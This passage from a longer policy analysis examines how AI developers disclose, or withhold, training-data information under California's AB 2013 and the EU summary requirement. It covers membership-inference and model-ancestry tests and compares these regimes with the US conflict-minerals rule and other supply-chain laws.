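| Company | How it acquired its data (of 12) | Size and make-up of the data (of 5) | Computing power and energy (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 1 |
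| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Many companies do not answer the easy questions more often than the hard ones, as they would if missing records explained their low scores. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, earned 11 of the 12 points for describing where its data came from, but none for the size of the data, which it could have counted from its own files. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the nine points for computing power, although one was for naming the company that supplied it, which they must know. Every other company in the table earned that point.

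Some companies have also stopped publishing figures they once gave. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it reported neither figure. It may not have kept the same logs for the model that researchers scored that year, but its 2024 report showed that it knew how to produce the numbers.

Companies could earn points on the 2025 index by admitting a gap. A developer that trained on rented machines could earn the point for energy by saying that it did not have the figure and naming the cloud company that did. If a contract prevented disclosure, saying so clearly was usually enough. A company that could not provide an answer therefore had little reason to leave it blank.

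This rule also makes IBM's high score weaker evidence of complete records than it looks. IBM and Writer, for example, both said they lacked information from the businesses that run their models about how people use those models. For data, the index asked only for the five largest sources of each kind, so IBM could earn full marks without knowing who wrote any particular web page.

IBM's example shows that a commercial developer can record and publish its main data sources, computing power and energy use, but not that other developers kept such records. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run and $4 million for processing data. The largest developers spend far more on training. This difference in scale hardly matters for calculating computing power, because a developer multiplies the same few quantities whether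 it uses a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. But tracing the sources of a web crawl gets harder as the crawl grows, so IBM's success there is weaker evidence of what a frontier developer could do.

### What four developers published

A disclosure can be specific enough for an outsider to check, or so general that almost any developer could have written it. It can also state that the developer does not know. Most of what the largest developers have published about their training data is general.

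OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, its response to AB 2013, covers all the company's public systems in a page of short paragraphs. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and says that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used it in 2021. Apart from these dates, it contains almost nothing an outsider could check, and it does not describe any fact as unknown. Anthropic's response is longer and goes through the twelve items one by one, but neither company names a dataset, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Shen and colleagues report that Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

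A company can use the word "may" in these statements even when it knows the answer. OpenAI says its data includes material that "may be protected by copyright", but it can know that some of it is without tracing who wrote it. OpenAI also says that some of its data "may include" personal information, whereas Google says that some of its datasets do.

Shen and colleagues describe a similar habit in food labelling. After the United States began requiring labels to mention sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little. A developer that says its data "may include" every kind of protected material also lowers its risk of a penalty, but gives readers as little information as those labels.

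The EU form is more detailed, but large developers were slow to use it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five completed summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The number rose sharply around 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine. AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 that week in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and it names another 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the group could not find one.

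Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026. Nothing in that summary looks as though it took eight months to find out. The table compares it with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) from SpacexAI (formerly xAI).

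| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpacexAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Specific: Common Crawl | Partly specific: Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | General | General |
| Period of crawling | Specific: about March 2013 to May 2026 | Specific: March 2024 to July 2026 | The model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025, instead of a period | Specific: January 2024 to June 2026 |
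| Websites crawled most | General | General | General | General, except for X |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Specific for three of its own models, general for other companies' | General: types of model only | Partly specific: the Gemini 3 family | Specific for Grok 4.3, general for the rest |
| Private datasets | General | General | General | General |
| Collection dates of smaller public datasets | None given | None given | None given | Declared unknown |

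The row on websites is the best evidence of withholding. The Commission requires large providers to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, but the AI Accountability Lab found no provider that had named the websites in its August review. Five days after the review, SpacexAI updated its summary and mentioned one website, its own social network, X.

OpenAI's summary suggests that it had the domain names. The company says it used a list published by the US government to remove websites known for persistent copyright infringement from its training data. It could do that only if it knew which website each page came from, so the information would be missing now only if OpenAI had deleted the addresses after filtering. SpacexAI describes using the same list, and it was still crawling in June 2026, almost a year after the Commission published the form. Both companies probably have the domain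 names, so it is much more likely that they withheld them.

The same reasoning applies to several other general answers. Anthropic says that some of its synthetic data came from its own unreleased models, and it must know which ones. OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" when asked whether it had commercial licensing agreements with rights holders, and wrote that it enters into "broad partnerships". It has the contracts, so it could have explained what they license. Most providers that name Common Crawl do not say which version they used, according to the AI Accountability Lab, but a developer has to choose one of Common Crawl's dated releases before downloading anything.

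It is less clear what OpenAI knows about the models that other companies used to produce data for it. Its summary mentions "third-party models" without naming them. OpenAI may be withholding the names to protect a supplier, or it may not know them because a supplier's staff used chatbots without reporting it.

Outsiders can catch errors in specific answers more easily than in vague ones. OpenAI's EU summary dates its crawling from about March 2013, but the company was founded in 2015, and its Californian statement says that it began collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else had collected. Neither document explains the difference, but readers can at least ask about it. They could not have noticed it if both documents had said only "publicly available data".

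### The one declared unknown

Of the four EU summaries, only SpacexAI's says outright that the company does not know something. Its box for smaller public datasets describes material from public repositories, online platforms and specialised websites, and adds "dates of data collection not known". The company had left that box empty in the first version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July. In this case at least, the blank covered something that the company now says it does not know.

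The new entry gives no reason, so it is not quite a stated gap. It may well be true for some of the datasets, since compilers often fail to record when they collected their material. But SpacexAI uses the same phrase for every smaller public dataset it trained on, and it would be surprising if none of them came with a date. The company could also have said when it downloaded them. A reader cannot tell whether SpacexAI looked for the dates and failed to find them, or did not look.

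Missing summaries are equally hard to interpret. The AI Accountability Lab could not find one for several of IBM's Granite 4 models or for Writer's Palmyra X5. Writer had earned every point on computing power for Palmyra X5 in the Transparency Index. The group calls its list preliminary, and the summaries may exist elsewhere. If they do not exist, the companies probably did not leave them out for lack of records.

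### What it would take to check an answer

An outsider who suspects an answer is incomplete needs more than another description. Shen and colleagues divide transparency into levels according to what the developer hands over.

| Level | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the dataset: its size, types of source and processing |
| 1b | A description of the supply chain: vendors, licences, consent and pay |
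| 2a | A yes or no to the question whether a given text is in the data |
| 2b | A sample or part of the data |
| 2c | All the data |

AB 2013 and the EU summary stay at level 1. The journalist who wrote about damp in rented flats wants to know whether the developer used her article, and a description like "publicly available text" doesn't help her find out. She needs level 2a disclosure, which no current policy requires. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a law's purpose and the disclosures it requires the *specification gap*.

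Their *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires and what authorities can make companies do. Food labels are a discouraging precedent. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products in a random sample misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later stopped checking by random sample, even though they could test the food in a laboratory. By contrast, Shen and colleagues say that AB 2013's statements are too general to verify with access to the model alone.

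An *impact gap* exists when publishing information does not change what companies do. For example, if every developer admitted to training on copyrighted books, customers could not switch to a developer that had avoided them.

Level 2a would help distinguish missing information from withheld information, since a developer can answer questions at that level only if it still has the data or an index of it. But someone with access to the data would have to check the answers. Even then, the result would depend on what counts as "in the data". An auditor who searches for the journalist's exact sentences will miss a translation or close paraphrase of her article.

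### Testing whether a model trained on a text

*Membership inference* is a way to estimate whether a text was in a model's training data when the developer will not say. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training raises the probability of the words in the training texts, so the model tends to predict those texts slightly better than similar texts it was not trained on.

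To test the article on damp, an investigator feeds it to the model and records the probability of each actual word, given the words before it. Suppose the average is 14%. Plain writing is easier to predict than unusual writing, so the investigator compares this with the average for similar articles that the developer cannot have used. If that average is 10%, the difference suggests that the model trained on the journalist's article. The investigator then sets a cut-off. A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the texts that the developer did use.

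Fair articles for comparison are hard to find. Articles published after the developer finished training cannot have been used in it, but they mention new people and events, which also makes them harder for the model to predict. The test may then detect an article's age instead of whether it was used in training. The investigator also needs the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

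Error rates for such tests vary because a text that appeared hundreds of times in the training data leaves a much stronger trace than one that appeared once, and a test that works on one model may do badly on another.

As with detectors of AI-written text, even a test with fairly low error rates can mislead. Suppose a test flags 80% of the texts a developer used and 5% of those the developer didn't use. An investigator tests 1,000 articles, of which the developer used 100. The test flags 80 of those and 45 of the other 900, so 80 of its 125 positive results, or 64%, are correct. That percentage depends heavily on how many of the articles the developer used.

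| Articles used, out of 1,000 | Correct positives | False alarms | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | About 50 | 14% |

The journalist could not rely on one positive result, but a newspaper could learn more by testing its whole archive. If the developer had used none of 1,000 articles, the newspaper would expect about 50 positives and would rarely get more than 70 by chance. A result of 125 would therefore be strong evidence that the developer had used some of the archive, although the newspaper could not tell which articles. This assumes that the 5% false-alarm rate holds for that newspaper. If its style were unusually easy to predict and the true rate were 12.5%, it would get about 125 positives from a model that had never trained on its work.

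Investigators can also try to make the model reproduce the text, but this test can be wrong in both directions. A model can retain a text without ever producing it on request. It can also join fragments of other texts to produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data, according to research that Shen and colleagues cite.

A publisher that plans ahead can get a more reliable answer by using a *canary*, a unique piece of text planted to detect copying. It could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one on its website and keep the others secret. If a later model assigns the published string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the odds of that happening by chance are one in 1,000. But a canary cannot detect copying from crawls made before it was published, and a developer's filters may remove a string that looks like gibberish.

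Any positive result shows at most that the model trained on the text. The journalist's article was on two websites, and the test cannot show which copy the developer used or what the developer knows. If the developer had denied using the article, a reliable positive would show that the denial was false. If the developer had only failed to mention the newspaper, it might have hidden the source or lost the web address when it removed duplicates.

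### Testing whether one model descends from another

Tests of ancestry work best when the weights of both models are public. Developers who train from scratch start with random weights, so two models trained separately have largely unrelated weights even if they use the same design and data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. An investigator can therefore calculate the correlation between the two models' corresponding weights. For two unrelated models with seven billion weights each, chance would almost never produce a correlation as high as 0.001, whereas a lightly fine-tuned model may have a correlation close to 1 with its parent.

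A developer that wants to hide that its model was derived from another can rearrange the model's weights. Swapping units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change the model's output, but a simple comparison of the weights would miss the match. A good test therefore has to look for such rearrangements or measure something they do not alter.

The comparison shows that two models are related, but not how. In the earlier example, Legal and Chat would have similar weights because both came from Base, though neither descends from the other. Investigators need release dates or other evidence to work out which came first. *Spanner* found two mismatches between models and their declared parents, but these do not give an error rate, because nobody established whether the labels or the comparison was wrong.

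Distillation is much harder to detect. Chat started from Base's weights but learned from a closed chatbot's answers, so comparing weights would reveal its link to Base but not to the chatbot. Investigators can instead look for distinctive mistakes that both models make, as Anthropic's staff did when they recognised Claude 3's falsehoods. A chatbot's owner can also watermark its output and check whether a competitor's model reproduces the watermark. Either method may show that the competitor trained on the chatbot's text, but the competitor may have collected that text from the web without knowing that a chatbot had written it.

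### What no test on the model can recover

Suppose one developer buys the journalist's article and another copies it from a pirate site. If the words are the same, they have the same effect on training, so neither model contains any trace of how its developer got the text.

| Fact | Evidence that could establish it |
|---|---|
| Whether the writer consented | The agreement, or the writer |
| Which licence covered the copy | The contract, or a saved copy of the licence |
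| What the developer paid, and to whom | Invoices and bank records |
| When the developer bought the data | Invoices and delivery records |

Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend heavily on complaints from data owners and workers for facts like these, because those people know when a published statement is wrong. A test cannot establish that a list of datasets is complete, because investigators can test only for datasets they suspect are missing.

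Most of the facts in the table concern a developer's own purchases. Companies normally keep contracts and invoices for tax and accounting, so a developer that claims not to know what it paid for a recent dataset is less believable than one that claims not to know who wrote a web page. It is more plausible that a developer does not know what a vendor's subcontractor paid.

### Why companies may say less than they know

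A developer that names its sources gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Shen and colleagues argue that a company may rationally break a disclosure law if a full answer would expose it to larger claims under copyright or privacy law. California's penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. That equals the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations.

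Private lawsuits do little to correct this. To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, a writer would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, not just that it trained on her work. She could not collect the civil penalties, so she would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement, which requires the information the developer left out.

Fear of lawsuits does not prove that a particular company is hiding something. A developer that licensed all its data may still keep its sources secret from competitors, which is the reason xAI gave for challenging AB 2013. But fear of lawsuits can affect which records developers keep. A list of every website in a crawl is a risk to a company that expects to be sued, and deleting it may carry no penalty if the law lets the company answer "unknown" without explaining why. The company may then no longer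 have information that it would otherwise have withheld.

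## The US conflict-minerals rule and what companies reported

Between 2014 and 2023, more than a thousand companies a year told the US stock-market regulator what they knew about the origin of certain metals in their products, and many said they could not find out. Unlike California's AB 2013, the conflict-minerals rule allows a company to answer "unknown", but only if it has first made a reasonable search.

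Congress ordered the rule in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were raising money from mines, for example by charging miners for access, and Congress hoped public reporting would cut off some of this income. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in August 2012. It covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the DRC and nine neighbouring countries.

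### Who reports, and how hard they must look

*US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the rule applies only to companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. Such a company must report if it makes a product, or has one made, that needs one of the four metals to work or to be produced. For example, a listed phone maker must report on the tin in its solder, but a shop that only sells other companies' phones does not have to report. Private companies do not have to report either, though many collect the same information because their customers demand it.

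A company that uses one of the metals starts with a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". The SEC did not prescribe the steps, but it expects the company to design the inquiry sensibly and carry it out in good faith. The company may rely on other parties' statements if those statements are reasonably reliable, name the facilities that processed the metal, and show that it came from outside the ten countries or from scrap. If the inquiry indicates either of those origins, the company briefly describes the inquiry on a document called Form SD and has nothing more to do under the rule that year.

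If the company has reason to believe that its metals may have come from the ten countries and may not be scrap, it must go on to *due diligence*, a fuller investigation into where the metals came from, which businesses handled them and whether armed groups benefited. Nearly all companies use guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and this guidance includes independent audits of smelters. Companies publish what they learn in a second document, the Conflict Minerals Report, which typically lists the products, the known smelters and the countries those smelters buy from.

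The rule therefore sets a knowledge standard. A company cannot answer "unknown" without first asking, but it does not have to keep searching until it has an answer.

The SEC originally meant to let companies report an unknown origin only temporarily. Companies were to describe products as "DRC conflict free" or as having "not been found to be" conflict free. For products they could not classify after due diligence, the SEC added the label "DRC conflict undeterminable", which large companies could use for two years and smaller ones for four. After that, companies would have had to describe a product of unknown origin the same way as one whose metals had financed a militia. A court struck down part of the rule in April 2014, weeks before the first reports were due. SEC staff then told companies that they did not have to use any of the labels, so the time limits lost their force before any company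 reached them.

### From a tin mine to a circuit board

Suppose a miner in the eastern DRC digs 50 kilograms of tin ore. An official at the mine puts the ore in a bag and attaches a numbered tag. A trader buys the bag along with many others and sells them to an exporter, who ships them to a smelter abroad. As long as the ore stays in its bag, anyone with access to the records can look up the tag number and identify which mine the ore came from.

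The smelter empties the bag into a furnace with 100 tonnes of ore from 20 mines. If it kept its purchase records, it can list the mines and how much ore each supplied. But because each bar of metal contains tin from all of them, the smelter could not trace a bar to a single mine even with better records.

A solder maker then buys bars from four such smelters, so its solder may contain tin from 80 mines. A factory uses the solder to attach chips to circuit boards. A server company buys boards from three factories, and if each relies on different smelters, the tin may come from any of 240 mines. The server company has to file with the SEC, but it has dealt only with the three factories.

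Real supply chains can be harder to follow. In *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes electronic parts that go back and forth between two or three factories before moving on. One person in the industry told GAO that a company may work with about 1,000 suppliers.

### What the companies found

GAO estimated the results of the companies' searches from random samples of their filings. The table combines figures from its 2024 report, *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) and *Conflict Minerals* (2023). The last column is the product of the two before it.

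| Year of filing | Companies that filed | Did due diligence | Of those, could not determine the source | As a share of all filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,283 | 79% | 67% | About 53% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 89% | 53% | About 47% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 94% | 62% | About 58% |

The often-repeated figures of 67%, 53% and 62% are shares of the companies that did due diligence. Most companies that had ruled out the region as a source, or found that they used only scrap, did not reach that stage.

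The estimates also have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points. GAO read 100 filings in each of 2022 and 2023. Results from two samples of that size would have to differ by about 15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so neither the fall to 53% nor the rise to 62% is firm evidence that tracing got worse or better.

The share of companies whose initial inquiry led to a preliminary conclusion about their metals' country of origin rose from 49% in 2015 to 63% in 2023, which GAO considers a statistically significant increase. The increase came from companies that concluded their metals might have come from the region, whose share grew from 29% to 47%. A company can reach that conclusion just by learning that one smelter on its list buys from Rwanda, even if none of the Rwandan metal went into its products. In 2023, none of the sampled companies could rule out the region after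 due diligence.

Congress mainly wanted to know whether the metals had financed armed groups. In 2015, about 97% of the companies that did due diligence could not tell. By 2023, 15% could tell, and all of them reported that their metals had not financed armed groups. Yet when the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines in the eastern DRC between 2021 and 2023, it found soldiers, armed groups or criminal networks interfering at 35% of the small tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and 55% of the small gold sites.

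The companies that gave a clear answer may have had cleaner suppliers. But a company that suspects a link to a militia has little reason to finish its search, since "could not determine" carries no penalty and confirming the link would be embarrassing. People in the industry told GAO that some companies feared a consumer backlash if they disclosed risks, and that companies hesitate to declare their metals clean without full certainty. A company that reports "could not determine" may therefore suspect a link or may only be unable to rule one out, and readers of the filings cannot tell which.

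Complex supply chains also made reporting difficult. Yong Kim and Gerald Davis studied the first year's filings in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (2016) and found that almost 80% of companies said they could not determine the country of origin, while only about 1% could confidently declare themselves conflict-free. Companies that operated in many countries or had large, dispersed supply chains were less likely to make that declaration, which suggests that reluctance alone does not explain the gaps.

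GAO's series ends with the 2023 filings because its 2024 report was the last the law required. Companies still file under the same requirements, with the latest reports due on 1 June 2026.

### Why companies ask about smelters

Few companies try to trace metal back to a mine. Most try to identify the smelters and refiners that processed it, then find out whether those facilities buy responsibly. GAO has called these facilities a "choke point" because there are thousands of mines and manufacturers but a limited number of facilities that turn ore into metal.

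An estimated 95% of companies that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, nearly always with a standard form called the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. Each supplier names the smelters it knows of and asks its own suppliers to do the same. The filing company then compares the names with a list of facilities that have passed an audit. The Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, one of the audit programmes, uses independent assessors to examine how a smelter chooses and checks its sources. One audit can serve every manufacturer that uses the smelter's metal, so hundreds of companies do not each have to send inspectors.

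It also gives manufacturers some power over businesses they have never dealt with. One company told GAO that it had removed from its supply chain every facility that failed the standard. Large buyers can do this more easily than small ones, and replacing a supplier several steps away can be slow and expensive.

Among companies that surveyed their suppliers in 2023, an estimated 42% reported that some had not replied, and 43% of all companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some distributors refused to take part because they had not manufactured anything. Other suppliers gave too much information. A supplier that uses 60 smelters across its whole business may list all 60, even though the part it sold to the filing company contains metal from only two. The filing company then has no way to remove the 58 irrelevant names.

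A manufacturer may know that all its smelters passed an audit and still not know which countries its minerals came from. Smelters regard their sources as commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes publish only a risk category for each facility, or one combined list of countries for all the facilities they audit. Some companies therefore report that they "could not determine" the origin when the smelter has it on file. According to GAO, companies could get better information by contacting smelters directly, but most do not.

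The audits depend largely on documents that someone could have forged before the ore arrived. Smelters can also leave the programmes, and some argue that they need not take part because many of their direct customers are not subject to the SEC rule.

### What tags achieve, and why gold escapes them

Tagging schemes are meant to give smelters reliable documents. Once inspectors confirm that a mine is free of armed groups, officials can bag and tag its ore. The schemes also collect incident reports. One organisation working in the DRC, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year, 159 of them highly serious. In one incident, a militia reportedly fired shots around a mine, burned a mining police officer's house and kidnapped his family. A manufacturer relying on supplier surveys would probably never have heard about it.

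A tag on a bag of ore does not prove which mine the ore came from. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had allowed ore from uninspected mines, including some occupied by armed groups, to receive the tags of approved mines. Inspections are also hard to keep up to date. A DRC official told GAO that teams had visited only about two thirds of the country's small mines between 2017 and 2021, although mines with the best rating are supposed to be inspected every year.

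War can make the system fail. United Nations experts reported in December 2023 that checks on tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province. Smugglers took some of the ore to Rwanda, whose recorded tantalum exports rose by 50% in 2023. Once the ore had Rwandan papers, a smelter could buy it in good faith.

Gold is much harder to control. It is valuable enough to carry across a border in a pocket, and anyone with simple equipment can melt it and mix it with other gold. Taxes also encourage smuggling. IMPACT, a nongovernmental organisation, estimated that exporting small-scale gold legally cost 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province. UN experts reported in 2019 that most gold from small mines left the DRC through neighbouring countries, usually for Dubai. Regional buyers can mix it into the official supply there or on the way, with new papers that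 show a false origin.

Scientists can sometimes check a shipment's papers by testing the mineral. Ore from different deposits contains different impurities, so a laboratory can compare the shipment with samples taken at the mine it supposedly came from. In 2021, a Swiss refiner and the University of Lausanne developed such a test for newly mined gold. The test can expose a false claim of origin if the laboratory has good reference samples and the gold has not been mixed with metal from elsewhere, but it cannot show whether a militia taxed the miners.

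### Effects in the Congo

GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC. It compared territories that the law probably affected most with others in the region, before and after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Violence spread around small-scale gold mines. GAO linked the law to a 43% to 95% increase in the likelihood of a violent event in a given month in the average affected territory with gold mines.

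This does not prove that company reports caused the increase. GAO measured from July 2010 because businesses began to react to the Act immediately, but no company filed a report until 2014. The affected territories were also largely those where the DRC's president banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011, so the comparison may partly reflect the ban. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods and findings, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its results.

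GAO's summary of other research describes similar harm, especially in the early years. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) found that the Act made armed groups more likely to loot and attack civilians before 2013, perhaps to replace lost mining income. Jeffrey Bloem (2023) found that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016 and that the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fell by 42% to 51%. Bloem suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join an armed group.

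Many buyers had found it easier to stop buying from the region than to investigate their sources there. A letter to President Trump from leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) repeats a Rwandan mining minister's complaint that the rule had created an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. A manufacturer that moved its purchases to another continent could give a simple answer on Form SD, while one that kept buying from carefully run Congolese mines had to do due diligence and explain its sourcing.

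The evidence is more favourable for tin, tantalum and tungsten, the three metals that tagging schemes cover. Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found that after companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of mines for these metals and more likely in territories with an average number of gold mines. UN experts and a US State Department cable also described fewer opportunities for armed groups at tin, tantalum and tungsten sites. A 2020 study found that people living where tagging schemes operated reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers but did not feel safer.

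These findings suggest that armed groups moved to gold, the metal that was hardest to trace. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the SEC rule does not reach, so buyers there had less reason to ask where it came from. The rule changed behaviour where someone could check a metal's origin, but part of the harm moved to trade that the rule did not cover.

It was probably unrealistic to expect a reporting rule to end the fighting. Ethnic tensions, corruption, poverty and interference by neighbouring countries contribute to it, and armed groups have other sources of money. The M23 rebels, for example, earned about $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods at one border crossing. GAO, as quoted by the law firm blog Cooley PubCo, concluded that transparency will probably remain important but that the rule alone has not been enough.

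### The court ruling and the rule's weak enforcement

The National Association of Manufacturers challenged the rule in court. In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of it but found that forcing companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated the First Amendment. The judges thought the phrase made a company confess to moral responsibility for the war in the Congo. The court confirmed its decision in August 2015.

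The SEC had planned to use the unconstitutional phrase for unknown origins too, once the temporary label expired. A company with no evidence either way would have had to describe its product in words that sounded like an admission. A plain entry such as "country of origin not known" does not imply wrongdoing and would be easier to defend. AB 2013 likewise requires developers to provide descriptions rather than judge their products, which is one reason the ruling helps xAI less in *X.AI v. Bonta* than it may appear to.

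Enforcement weakened after the case ended. In April 2017 the SEC's staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that skipped due diligence and the Conflict Minerals Report. That position was still in place in 2026, according to *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a client notice from the law firm Skadden. Companies must still make a good-faith effort to determine their minerals' country of origin and describe what they found. The staff's announcement does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could in theory enforce the whole rule at any time.

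Most companies carried on as they had before the announcement. Ropes & Gray attributes this to habit and to confusion about what the announcement allows, and one person in the industry told GAO that companies feared losing business if they stopped. The share of filers that did due diligence was higher in 2023 than in 2015, but that share counts only companies that still file. Their number fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022 before rising slightly. SEC officials say mergers and companies leaving the stock market may explain the drop, while industry sources suspect that some companies stopped filing because they expected no penalty.

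Independent checks of the reports have almost disappeared. Since 2014 a company has needed an audit of its Conflict Minerals Report only if it chooses to call a product "DRC conflict free", and in 2023 seven of the 1,017 filers submitted an audit. These audits examine whether the company followed a recognised procedure and described it correctly, not whether its conclusion about the metal is true. Congress had told the Commerce Department to assess the audits' accuracy, but Commerce officials said in 2016 that they lacked the expertise. The department later reviewed one year's audits, but by February 2026 it had not carried out GAO's recommendation to plan the work properly.

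The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7085* (2026) would repeal the conflict-minerals rule. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill in January by 30 votes to 24, according to wtfvote.us' *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (2026). In June the committee's leaders asked the president to end, revise or waive the requirements. They cited a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. That would average about $540,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014.

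The letter also quotes the law professor Jeff Schwartz, who found that the filings contained too little information for the law to work as Congress intended. But Schwartz blamed the companies' efforts as well as the law and the SEC's rules, so his finding supports better reporting and enforcement at least as much as repeal.

### Does AI have a smelter?

The SEC rule depends on smelters because they are few, most of the metal passes through them, and they keep records of what they buy. Several kinds of organisation in AI share some of these features.

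| Candidate | Why it resembles a smelter | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset compilers | Many developers train on the same few public datasets | Developers' own crawls and private purchases |
| Model repositories | One site, Hugging Face, distributes most open models | Closed models, and parents that uploaders do not name |
| Cloud companies | They supply chips to many developers and log their use | Developers' own data centres, and the content of the data |

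Dataset compilers are the closest equivalent to smelters in AI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl in their EU summaries, so one careful examination of that archive would help to describe part of the data behind several frontier models. The same is true of the most popular smaller datasets. But a developer can bypass compilers by running its own crawler more easily than a manufacturer can build its own smelter.

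Hugging Face is more like a warehouse, storing models that other people have made. It usually knows only what the uploader tells it, although it could compare each new model's weights with those already on the site. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips a developer rented and for how long, but they normally have no reason to look at the training data, and their customers would object if they did.

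A dataset compiler could trace its sources better than any smelter. Smelting makes tin from different mines indistinguishable, but combining datasets leaves every article intact. The compiler can keep each article's web address and date beside it, even in a collection of billions.

In other respects data is harder to trace than ore. A laboratory can sometimes test ore for its origin, but the words of an article do not show where a developer got it. A mine can also sell each tonne of ore only once, so if one that normally produces ten tonnes a month suddenly sells thirty, an inspector can suspect that someone is passing off smuggled ore as the mine's own. An investigator cannot use similar counts to find out who has a copy of a dataset, because the compiler still has all of it, unchanged, after any number of downloads.

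AI disclosure laws could also have side effects like those in the Congo. If developers face awkward questions after naming a poorly documented public dataset, they may stop using it and buy private data instead, about which the EU form requires much less detail. The public would then learn less, even though the disclosures looked tidier. Small compilers, such as volunteers who collect text in a language with few other datasets, might lose users because they lack the resources for the paperwork, even if they gathered their material fairly.

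Gaps in records can also last longer for AI models than for metals. A smelter that fails an audit in March can change its suppliers and may be selling metal with better records by September. A model trained in 2024 on data of unknown origin will have the same gap in every later disclosure, unless someone finds the missing records or its developer trains a replacement.

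## How other supply-chain laws treat unknown origins

Under the conflict-minerals rule, a company can search for the origin of its metals, report that it could not determine it, and keep selling its products. Lawmakers and regulators treat missing information differently for other goods, and some of their rules impose high costs on companies that don't know where their goods came from.

| Rule | If a company does not know | Who mainly bears the cost |
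|---|---|---|
| US ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour | Customs may keep the goods out | The importer |
| EU deforestation regulation | The company may not sell the goods | The company, and farmers without records |
| US reporting rule for PFAS chemicals | It may answer "not known" after a reasonable search | The company for the search, the public for the gap |
| California's law on suppliers' emissions | It must estimate | Readers, who get a less accurate figure |
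| Software bills of materials | The author marks the gap | The buyer, who must investigate or accept the risk |

### Presuming that goods involved forced labour

The United States began enforcing the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in June 2022. The act concerns Xinjiang, a region of China where the state has detained Uyghurs and other minorities and forced them to work. If goods come wholly or partly from Xinjiang, or from a company on a government list, US customs must presume that forced labour produced them and refuse them entry. An importer can argue that the goods have no such link and so fall outside the act. Otherwise it needs what U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics* calls "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods were made without forced labour.

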